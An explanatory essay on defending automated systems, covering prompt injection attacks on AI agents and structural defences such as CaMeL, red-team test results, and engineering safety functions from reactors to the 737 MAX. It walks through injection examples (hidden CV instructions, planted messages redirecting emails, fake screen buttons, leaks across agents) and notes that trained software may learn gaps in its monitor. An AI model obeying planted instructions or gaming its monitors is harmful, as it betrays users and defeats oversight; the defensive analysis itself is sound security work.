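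A deception that works on one system can also work on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested and on several model families.

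### Four kinds of deceptive input

- False data: a gang member uploads a payslip for a job that does not exist.
- Inputs altered to cause misclassification: someone puts a few stickers on a stop sign, and a self-driving car's software takes it for a different sign, although any human driver would still stop.
- Poisoned training data: the office retrains its fraud detector each year on past claims. The gang spends a year filing small, plausible claims in one unusual format, and the detector learns to treat that format as a sign of honesty.
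- Prompt injection: a job applicant adds a line of white text to a CV, telling the software to rank this candidate first.

A forged payslip deceives even someone who reads it correctly, whereas the stickers work only because software reads signs differently from people. Researchers have made altered signs that still fool software as the distance, angle and brightness change. According to Bagchi and colleagues, most defences against such alterations fit one model and one known attack, and may fail when the owner retrains the model or the attacker changes method. Poisoning does its damage before the claim arrives, so a check on today's claims can miss it.

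Attackers can use a protective system's inputs to turn it against its owner. Suppose a university installs software that watches its network and blocks traffic that looks like an attack. Someone who wants the university offline could flood it with traffic, but that takes a lot of machines. Jisc points out that it is easier to show the software real or faked signs of an attack until it disconnects the university. Jisc advises first asking what each of the system's powers could do at worst, such as blocking all traffic or deleting all mail, and adding protection if the answer is unacceptable.

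### Where the data came from, and whether anything else agrees

The benefits office receives income figures from the tax agency, over a connection that verifies the sender, and from claimants, who can upload anything. It can record the source of each figure and limit how the figure is used accordingly. For example, an uploaded payslip might be enough to open a query but not to raise a payment.

A label showing whether data has been verified has to carry over to any value calculated from that data. If the software adds a verified wage to an unverified one, the total is unverified. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI agents. It ranks sources in four levels, from fixed text in the agent's own plan, the most trusted, to anything a language model has extracted from outside material, the least. A calculated value takes the level of its least trusted input.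 The same record-keeping helps with poisoned training data, because an office that knows where each example came from can remove those from a fraudulent source and retrain the model.

Someone still has to assign the first label correctly. Narisetty and colleagues argue that every system they surveyed under-specifies this step. Most label whatever the user types as trusted, even though the user may have pasted in an attacker's text. One system, FIDES, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it, which is the reverse of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975.

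A figure may be wrong even when its label correctly shows who supplied it. The tax records behind robodebt were genuine. The office therefore also needs to compare important figures with a second source, such as the employer's return to the tax agency.

The second source helps only if the attacker can't falsify both. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of cross-checks on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. One check compared what the agent saw with the web page's underlying code, and another used a second AI model to confirm the first one's reading. The paper describes an attack on each. An advertiser supplies both the picture and the code for its part of a page, so a fake button could look consistent in both. In the attack on the two-model check, a subtly altered image led the first model to give an answer that looked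 plausible to the second. In the benefits office, the gang could register a sham company and file tax returns for its imaginary staff. That takes more money and effort than forging a payslip and leaves more evidence, so the cross-check is still worth having.

Cross-checks also flag honest people. If employers' returns were late or mistyped for 2% of honest claims, the office would flag about 1,990 honest claims a day along with the gang's 500, so about four in five flagged claims would be honest. Refusing them all would repeat robodebt's mistake. The software could instead request more evidence, or pay a provisional amount until a corrected return arrives.

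### Keeping data from acting as instructions

A prompt injection attack gets the system to follow the attacker's instructions, and it can work without giving the system any false information. Narisetty and colleagues trace the problem to a much older one, in which web attackers typed database commands into forms and careless software pasted the text into its own command and ran the result. Developers solved this by defining the command first and inserting the user's text afterwards, so that the database could not run that text as a command. Trying to recognise malicious text had not solved the problem.

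A large language model (LLM) has no built-in boundary between its instructions and the text it reads, because both arrive as one stream of words. Research cited by Narisetty and colleagues found that neither careful prompting nor further training reliably gets a model to keep the two apart. Designers therefore have to put the boundary outside the model.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper gives six patterns for achieving this, each of which makes the agent less versatile.

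- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot can send a link to the customer's last order or to the password page, and nothing else.
- Plan then execute: the model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside data. If the user wants today's schedule sent to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to that address. A planted calendar entry could change the email's text, but not add a second email.
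- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no to whether a file is an invoice. A later step combines the answers.
- Dual LLM: a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads it but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers as sealed variables, which the privileged model can pass along without seeing what is in them.
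- Code then execute: the privileged model writes a complete program, and ordinary software runs it, calling a quarantined model where the program needs something read.
- Context minimisation: the system deletes text the model no longer needs. When a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote, the software turns the request into a database search and then deletes it, so that a demand for a discount hidden in the request can't affect the reply.

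Suppose the benefits office wants an AI agent to read claimants' letters about new jobs, births and changes of address. The obvious design gives one model both the letters and the power to edit files. A claimant could then hide an instruction in white text to approve their claim and redirect the next person's payments. With map-reduce, the office would divide the work differently.

1. Ordinary software identifies the claimant from the account that uploaded the letter, and ignores any name or claim number inside it.
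2. A fresh copy of the model reads that one letter. It has no tools and cannot see any other letter or file.
3. The model fills in a short form. It picks the type of change from a list of eight, and gives a date and a monthly income between 0 and 20,000. It can also mark the letter as unclear.
4. Ordinary software rejects any form that breaks the format, then applies the eligibility rules to that claimant's file alone.

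The most the hidden text can now do is make the model enter a false income for the person who sent the letter, who could have done the same by stating a false income in the visible text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about software that screens CVs. A malicious CV can still raise its own ranking, as a polished one can, but it cannot discredit the other candidates.

Some letters do not fit the form. A new address is neither a number nor a choice from a list, so the office would have to borrow from the dual LLM pattern and copy the address into the file as a sealed variable. If another AI system later drafts replies from that file, it must also treat the address as untrusted. The form has no box for an explanation that March's wages arrived in April, so the model would mark that letter as unclear. Caseworkers used to settle such cases with some discretion. A free-text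 box for explanations would help these claimants, but attackers could also use it to reach whichever model read it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to be enough. They also doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current kinds of model, so each of their patterns prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

### CaMeL

The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate its method with a small task in which a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a channel of messages and send him the time of a meeting.

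The privileged model receives the request and a description of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the text to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a security policy, a short piece of code that checks the tags and allows or refuses the action.

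An attacker who plants instructions in the channel can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. But the plan is already fixed, so the attacker can't add a step, such as forwarding the whole channel. The false address is also tagged as coming from untrusted messages, so a policy can block anything private from being sent to it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee more exactly. Outside data may determine which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it cannot create a new one. The policies must handle everything else, so they protect only against what the people who wrote them thought to prohibit.

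A fixed plan defeats many attacks by itself. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the banking section of AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and planted attacks. In 97 of its 144 pairings of a task with an attack, a sensible plan for the task never includes the action the attacker needs. For example, a plan that only summarises recent payments has no step for sending money. However, a plan can be too permissive. One task told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could run whichever tool the file named. With the policies off, the attack on that task sometimes succeeded.

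According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used nearly three times as much text, so it cost more to run. Later tests by other researchers found lower completion rates. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reported that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. When Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks, CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policies on and between 67% and 71% with them off.

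The designers of competing systems ran both tests, and CaMeL's performance depends on how carefully it is set up. Its planner has no access to the tools' output, so it must be given the format of what each tool returns in advance. The drop when the policies are turned on is harder to attribute to poor set-up, since it occurred within a single set-up. The 77% figure is probably near the top of what an organisation should expect, and strict policies may prevent it from completing half of its tasks.

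### What the 2026 successors add

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many organisations now divide work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, planted an instruction in the applicant database, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first two agents safely treated the planted instruction as data. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, any system in which agents give each other instructions and at least one tool returns untrusted data can lose CaMeL's guarantee.

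Multi-CaMeL is a defense that gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for sealed data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the second channel lowered the rate by another 3.2 points, or less than one point for the strongest models. If that pattern holds, this kind of security will lower completion rates less as models improve.

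CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the agent does anything. Suppose a security team forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent reached that step, perhaps after an hour's work. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the planner so that the plan can be corrected. It simplifies loops to keep the search manageable, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

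Agents that click around a screen are harder to plan for, because the planner has to anticipate every pop-up and error message without seeing any of them. Foerster and colleagues made such plans work with about 40 branches each, keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading undefended models. The attacks with fake buttons and altered images succeeded within these plans by steering the agent into a branch written for an innocent purpose.

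Garby and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the gaps in CaMeL's own tracking. They found, for example, that a program could reveal a secret by skipping a step, because CaMeL updates tags only on steps that run. Their replacement, LLMbda, has computer-checked proofs that untrusted data cannot influence protected actions unless the plan explicitly permits it. Their agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

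### Filters and trained resistance

Developers can instead leave the agent's design alone and try to make it recognise attacks. A filter can scan incoming text for planted instructions, or scan the agent's proposed actions for signs that it has followed some. Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions that appear in the wrong place. These methods don't provide the guarantee that changing the design can, but they suit tasks that nobody can plan in advance, such as finding a bug, where each step depends on what the last one revealed.

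Attackers who adapt to the defence have defeated many published filters. In one study, most of the twelve defences tested failed more than 90% of the time. Training a model to resist attacks can also protect it on fewer kinds of task than earlier tests suggested. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, on tasks that change as the agent works. Attacks succeeded more than four times as often as they had on AgentDojo, where the rate was 1.9%.

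Most tests of structural defences have used fixed lists of attacks, as did the tests that earned filters their good reputation. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security firm that builds on the structural approach, made a first attempt at a tougher test by writing an attack specifically for Progent, which enforces least privilege by checking each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 45% to 27%. The tailored attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers used one small model and one handwritten attack, and they suspect that disguising the attack made it less persuasive to the agent. A harder test could still give a different result, but an attacker facing this kind of defence has to do more than fool the model, because the rules must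 also permit the action.

Anthropic's auto mode, which replaced human approval in Claude Code, is the most prominent recent system that relies on recognizing attacks. It scans what the agent reads for planted instructions, and a classifier checks that each action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test it in July 2026 on 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or enabling fraud.

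| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0 of 720 on each model |
| The latest Claude models with no added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

The second row makes the first less informative about auto mode. If the average covers the same three models, the unprotected models failed about twice in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch. The result is mainly evidence that the models had become good at resisting these particular attacks. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode. It also used its own software to connect the agents to a browser, so the test did not include either company's built-in browser protections.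 OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Ten runs of one scenario are also closer to one independent test than to ten. Even with no failures in 72 independent scenarios, the system could still be vulnerable in about 4% of such scenarios.

An adaptive attacker appeared within three weeks of the original result's publication. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. Willison, who proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, had written that he would love to believe the original result.

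### False statements in the right format

The two attacks that got past LLMbda used the same simple trick. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker replaced the file with a request for a different payment, and the agent paid it. The file was supposed to specify whom to pay, so the attacker didn't have to smuggle an instruction into data. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and placed it outside what their system was meant to prevent.

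A designer can block this attack by never letting files determine payments. When Garby and colleagues did this, the attack failed, but on one model the system completed only 30 of 48 ordinary tasks, down from 36. Other systems ask the user to confirm the payment, which brings back a human reviewer who may approve it without reading it. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks like this one, where untrusted text has to determine an important action, the deepest open problem in the field.

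Every claim to the benefits office is a task of this kind, because the office pays people according to what they write. The gang doesn't need to hide white text in its letters. Each letter comes from a properly identified account and reports a false income within the permitted range, and the quarantined model copies the figure accurately into the correct box. The employer's tax return might contradict the figure, unless the gang has also registered itself as the employer.

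## A separate safety function that can overrule the decision-maker

The benefits office could put a small program between its eligibility software and the bank. The program takes no part in deciding claims. Before each batch of payments goes out, it holds the batch if its total differs from the total of the approved claims. The eligibility software cannot switch this program off or change its settings.

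A safety function is separate from the system that makes the decisions, and its only task is to block a dangerous action or bring the system to a safe state. Engineers keep it separate because software that decides well tends to be large and to change often, so nobody can check all of it. The safety function only has to recognise when to stop, so it can be a much smaller program that engineers can test thoroughly.

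### Reactors that shut themselves down

Nuclear engineers wrote this separation into their rules early because some reactor faults develop too fast for an operator to diagnose. In a typical pressurised water reactor, four instruments measure each important quantity, such as power, pressure or coolant flow. Each instrument's channel sends a shutdown signal if its reading crosses a fixed threshold. If two of the four channels send one, the logic opens breakers that cut the current holding the control rods above the core. The rods drop and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Requiring two signals prevents one broken sensor from shutting the plant down needlessly, and if that sensor fails to detect a real fault, the other three channels can still trigger the shutdown.

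The American rules date from 1971, when the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* became Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations. Six of the criteria describe the protection system. CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* reproduces the text current in August 2026, in which the first five of these six require the following.

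- Criterion 20: the system senses trouble and starts the shutdown automatically.
- Criterion 21: no single failure disables it, and staff can test it while the reactor is running.
- Criterion 22: an earthquake, a maintenance job or an accident must not knock out the parallel channels together.
- Criterion 23: if it loses power, or meets extreme heat, fire or water, it fails into a safe state or another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable.
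- Criterion 24: it is separate from the ordinary control system, to the extent that the failure of any part they share still leaves a protection system that meets every requirement.

The danger behind Criterion 24 arises, for example, when the control and protection systems share one pressure sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system raises the pressure and the protection system detects nothing wrong.

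The criteria may change. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now administers them, proposed to rewrite core parts of Part 50. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC hoped to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

Some countries also specify how long automatic protection must work without operator action. Guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), sets this at about 30 minutes, and European and international guidance for power reactors uses the same figure. Suppose an alarm sounds at 10:00. The plant's safety case, the structured argument that it is acceptably safe, cannot depend on operators acting before 10:30. If analysis shows that they need 40 minutes to understand the fault, that time moves to 10:40. If their action then takes ten minutes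 and must be complete by 11:00, the margin is ten minutes.

ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design rule, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators take. Knight Capital's engineers had 45 minutes, and their attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers.

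Operators may still start a safety system before it starts itself, or recover one that has failed, but the design must not let them stop one that is responding correctly. A needless shutdown costs money, but people could die if an operator blocks a necessary one. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple tasks, such as a crane driver stopping the crane when an alarm sounds.

At the benefits office, a 30-minute rule would cover about 2,100 claims if the software runs day and night. But the staff go home for the weekend, so the automatic protection might have to suffice for 60 hours, or about 250,000 claims.

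NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* recounts that American regulators took up the question of timing in 1978, when existing plants still depended on operators in some emergencies. On 22 and 25 February 1983, operators at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey shut it down by hand after the automatic shutdown failed. Both trip breakers had stayed closed when the signal reached them. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes the failure to relays worn out through improper maintenance.

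### How often the guard itself fails

An idle safety function looks the same whether it works or not, so relays like Salem's can wear out unnoticed until a test or an emergency reveals the fault. Chemical plants and refineries have the same problem, and their engineers have a standard way to quantify it.

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and a second, IEC 61511, applies the same approach to process plants. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* describes a storage tank whose control system regulates the filling. If the control valve sticks open, the tank could overflow. A separate safety function, with its own level sensor, logic and valve, is there to prevent that.

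The average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the probability that such a function will not respond when something calls on it. It also equals the average fraction of the time for which the function is out of action. For a single component, a simple approximation is

PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nothing detects between tests, and T is the time between tests. Take a component with 2 such failures per million hours and a test once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Its chance of failing in any one year is 0.000002 × 8,760, or about 0.0175. A failure is about equally likely at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The PFD is therefore about 0.0088, which amounts to 77 hours a year without protection.

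For the same component, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate about 56 years to the first failure. At that rate, a site with 25 of them should expect to find one broken about every two years.

The standards group these probabilities into safety integrity levels, which appear in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024).

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
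| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

At 0.0088, the component's PFD falls just inside level 2. Testing it every two years instead of every year would double the PFD to 0.0175 and drop the component to level 1. A complete safety function needs a sensor, some logic and a valve, and their probabilities add up, so three components at 0.0088 each would make a level 1 function. A low enough PFD is not sufficient for a level, because the standards also regulate how engineers design the equipment and write its software. A programming mistake is present from the first day and does not occur at a steady rate per hour.

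These calculations overstate the guard's reliability if the tests are imperfect. The 61508 Association works through an example with three pressure sensors, a set of computer modules and a pair of valves. With perfect tests, and an allowance for failures that hit several parts at once, the function should fail about once in 717 demands. With more realistic tests, which reveal 90% of the sensors' hidden failures and 85% of the valves', it should fail once in 295. The valves account for about 80% of that risk and the computers for less than 0.1%, so a better computer would hardly help.

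Frequent testing also does not make up for a test that leaves something out. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a valve that staff can test fully only once every four years, which gives a PFD of 0.032. If they also move it part of the way every three months, the PFD falls to 0.015. Even if they moved it every hour, the PFD would still be about 0.014, because the partial test cannot show whether the valve closes completely. The benefits office would face the same limit if it tested its payment guard every night with a batch whose total was too high, but never with one that paid the right total to the wrong people.

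The formula holds only where demands are rare, which HSE puts at no more than one a year. A monitor that inspects 100,000 decisions a day is in continuous use, and for such functions the standards use the number of dangerous failures per hour instead. Where demands are frequent but not continuous, IEC 61511 permits either measure and gives no guidance on how to choose, as researchers at NTNU and SINTEF point out. Whichever measure it used, the office would have to plant test cases, because a monitor that has stopped working lets everything through and honest claimants have no reason to complain.

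### An attack on the guard

If a dangerous rise in pressure happens once in ten years, and the guard has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0088, the plant should expect an accident about once in 1,100 years. This estimate assumes that the pressure rise and the guard's failure are independent. An attacker who disables the guard and then raises the pressure can make both happen together.

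In 2017 attackers broke into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they reached it through the company's office network and the network that runs the plant. They installed malware, now known as Triton, that changed the software in the safety controllers' memory and gave them complete remote control. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers meant the system to operate unsafely while appearing normal.

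The malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation of the shutdown uncovered the intruders. The plant was lucky that the attackers made mistakes, but the design also helped, because the controllers stopped the plant when they detected an internal fault. After the August attack, the intruders broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

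The controllers also had a physical defence, a key that must be turned to a "program" position before anyone can change their software. According to the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, staff had left the key in that position.

Criterion 24 and its equivalents separate the protection system from the control system so that one fault cannot disable both. This separation does not necessarily stop an attacker who is looking for a way from one system to the other. In its original notice, the Atomic Energy Commission mentioned industrial sabotage only as a subject for possible later criteria.

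Industrial control systems have their own security standards, the IEC 62443 series, parts of which predate Triton. The owner divides the plant into zones whose equipment needs similar protection, and controls every connection between them. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with large resources. No formula converts between these levels, which describe the attacker, and safety integrity levels, which describe the equipment. Since 2020 the series has required owners to put safety equipment in zones physically or logically separate from other equipment.

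After Triton, the FBI advised plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks and their controllers in locked cabinets. Engineers' workstations for the safety system should never connect to any other network. Where other software needs the safety system's data, a one-way gateway can send it out while blocking incoming traffic. An alarm should appear whenever a controller's key is in the program position.

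The safety standards have moved more slowly. IEC 61511 has required a security risk assessment of safety systems since 2016, the year before Triton, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) still includes that edition's text. The draft scope of IEC 61508's third edition, which appears in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, requires designers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards but refers them to IEC 62443 for protection. In a 2022 mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, the chair of a German standards committee predicted that many people would be unhappy because the committee draft had "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

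Leaving the security details to a specialist standard is defensible because attack methods change faster than equipment such as valves. But a company could then satisfy its safety assessor by showing a low probability of failure on demand (PFD), while a separately funded security team never examines the safety controllers.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A reactor protection system can shut down a reactor by dropping the control rods, without being able to run it. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe shutdown, so its safety function needs a backup controller that can fly the aircraft.

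*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a general solution called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system because it performs better. A simple controller that engineers have verified serves as a backup. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

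Suppose a neural network drives a delivery vehicle at 20 metres per second, and the fallback program brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle then needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second. Between two checks the vehicle travels about 2 metres, and if the network accelerates at the motor's limit of, say, 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance grows to 41.2 metres. The monitor must therefore brake whenever an obstacle is closer than about 43.2 metres.

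The monitor needs no information about how the network works or why it is driving at a wall. But the guarantee depends on accurate figures for the motor and the brakes. If ice halved the braking force, the vehicle would need more than 80 metres to stop, and the monitor would act far too late.

Real systems have more variables than speed and distance. Sha's method for these systems uses an energy-like function V that always decreases while the simple controller is running. Engineers find the largest value c such that every state with V no greater than c is within all the safety limits. If the simple controller takes over in any of those states, V never exceeds c, so the system never crosses a limit. The system must therefore switch to the simple controller before V can exceed c.

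One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for about 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

Aviation has since made this arrangement a standard practice called run-time assurance. ASTM F3269, first published for drones in 2017 and broadened to other aircraft in 2021, specifies a complex function, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions, a switch, and a component that checks incoming data. Developers can then reserve their most rigorous checks for the parts other than the complex function. This saves a great deal of work, provided the recovery function works from every state in which the switch might activate it.

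### A system that overrules pilots

The best record of such a system comes from fighter aircraft, where the pilot is the unverified complex controller. The US Air Force attributed about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to working aircraft that flew into the ground, often because the pilot was disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Earlier equipment only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not respond to.

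The Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

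In May 2016 a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft dived. An instructor in another aircraft could only radio the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By 2019 the Air Force credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and later counts exceeded ten pilots.

Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. This is easy to judge when the pilot was unconscious, but harder when a disoriented pilot might have pulled up a second later. The count is still unusually good evidence, because with most safety functions nobody can identify afterwards which accidents they prevented.

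The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to get in the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid collisions. Pilots fly low on purpose, and they can override the system or switch it off. If it had taken control during ordinary low flying, most pilots would soon have switched it off. It therefore activates only at almost the last moment when the recovery would still work. It depends on an accurate position and an accurate map, and it cannot save an aircraft that is too slow to climb.

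### What a monitor can check in a learned system

Run-time assurance suits neural networks because it requires no proof about the network. Cofer and colleagues (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied it to a network that steers an aircraft on the ground using camera images. Standards bodies have started to address this kind of safeguard. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on AI and functional safety covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to the scope published by BSI. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

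The draft of IEC 61508 sorts AI software into classes. It covers class I, which engineers can develop with existing safety methods, and class II if they also follow TS 22440. According to BSI's text, it does not cover class III, which probably includes large language models. A conventional monitor outside such a model could still qualify under the standard, which is a strong reason to build one.

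Some defences for AI agents already resemble Simplex. CaMeL's interpreter checks each action against a policy and refuses any that violate it. That fallback is enough for many agents. A coding agent, for example, seldom causes a disaster by doing nothing. A monitor could have saved PocketOS's database just by checking whether the volume held live data.

Other developers use a second AI model as the monitor. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the comparison with human testers, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.11, just short of the lowest safety integrity level. This PFD understates the risk from an attacker, who can reuse any command that the classifier is found to miss, whereas a worn relay fails at random. Such a model can still catch dangers that nobody has managed to define, so it makes sense to use one alongside a conventional guard but not in place of it.

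A conventional safety monitor needs a definition of danger that it can check. It can measure height above the ground, for example, and everyone agrees which heights are dangerous. No instrument measures whether a benefits office has refused a claim unfairly, so a monitor there would have to check other things.

A separate monitor could block any demand for repayment unless the file contained payslips for the relevant weeks. This would have stopped a typical robodebt demand, which was calculated by spreading yearly income evenly over the year. However, the officials who wanted the scheme would also have decided whether to install the monitor. In an office that decides 100,000 claims a day and normally refuses 20%, the monitor could also hold all refusals if the day's rate passed 22%. Chance alone would almost never produce such a rise, but a fault that wrongly refused 1,000 people a day would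 raise the rate only to 21%, and the monitor would let those refusals through.

The office also has no equivalent of the pilot's five-second climb. If the monitor holds a refusal, the claimant still has no money, but if it pays everyone whose refusal it holds, the gang can easily exploit those payments.

If developers train the eligibility software with the monitor running and reward it for decisions the monitor allows, the software may learn where the monitor's rules have gaps, much as the gang does. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the training data, but the monitor will then block the software's decisions more often.

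Even a monitor with good rules would fail to flag the refusal of the claimant whose March wages arrived in April, because the payslips are genuine, the software added them up correctly, and the refusal cites the right regulation.

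## Redundant checks and why they fail together

If one monitor misses an error, a second might catch it. A redundant system has more parts than it needs, so it can lose one and still work. Suppose two programs each calculate what the benefits office owes a claimant. If they disagree, the office knows that at least one is wrong, but not which, so it has to hold the payment. With three programs, the office can use the answer that two of them agree on and pay on time. Two programs are therefore enough if the system can safely stop, but a system that has to keep running needs at least three.

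### The single-failure rule and the 737 MAX

The American reactor rules of 1971 require that no single failure can disable the protection system. Under these rules, several failures with one cause count as a single failure, which makes the requirement much harder to satisfy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly tells airliner designers to assume that any one part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to show that the aircraft would survive.

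Boeing broke this rule with the 737 MAX. Its new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a high reading from either vane was enough to activate MCAS. If a pilot corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later.

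On 29 October 2018 the left vane of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20° higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the left vane of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59° higher than the right one shortly after take-off, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

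Boeing classed a wrongful activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. The pilot was in effect the second safeguard, and in Boeing's assessment no single failure could cause a catastrophe.

Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to a Courthouse News report on a congressional investigation. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". CBS News reported that six internal Boeing documents recorded this over several years. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines, and the rules did not require it to.

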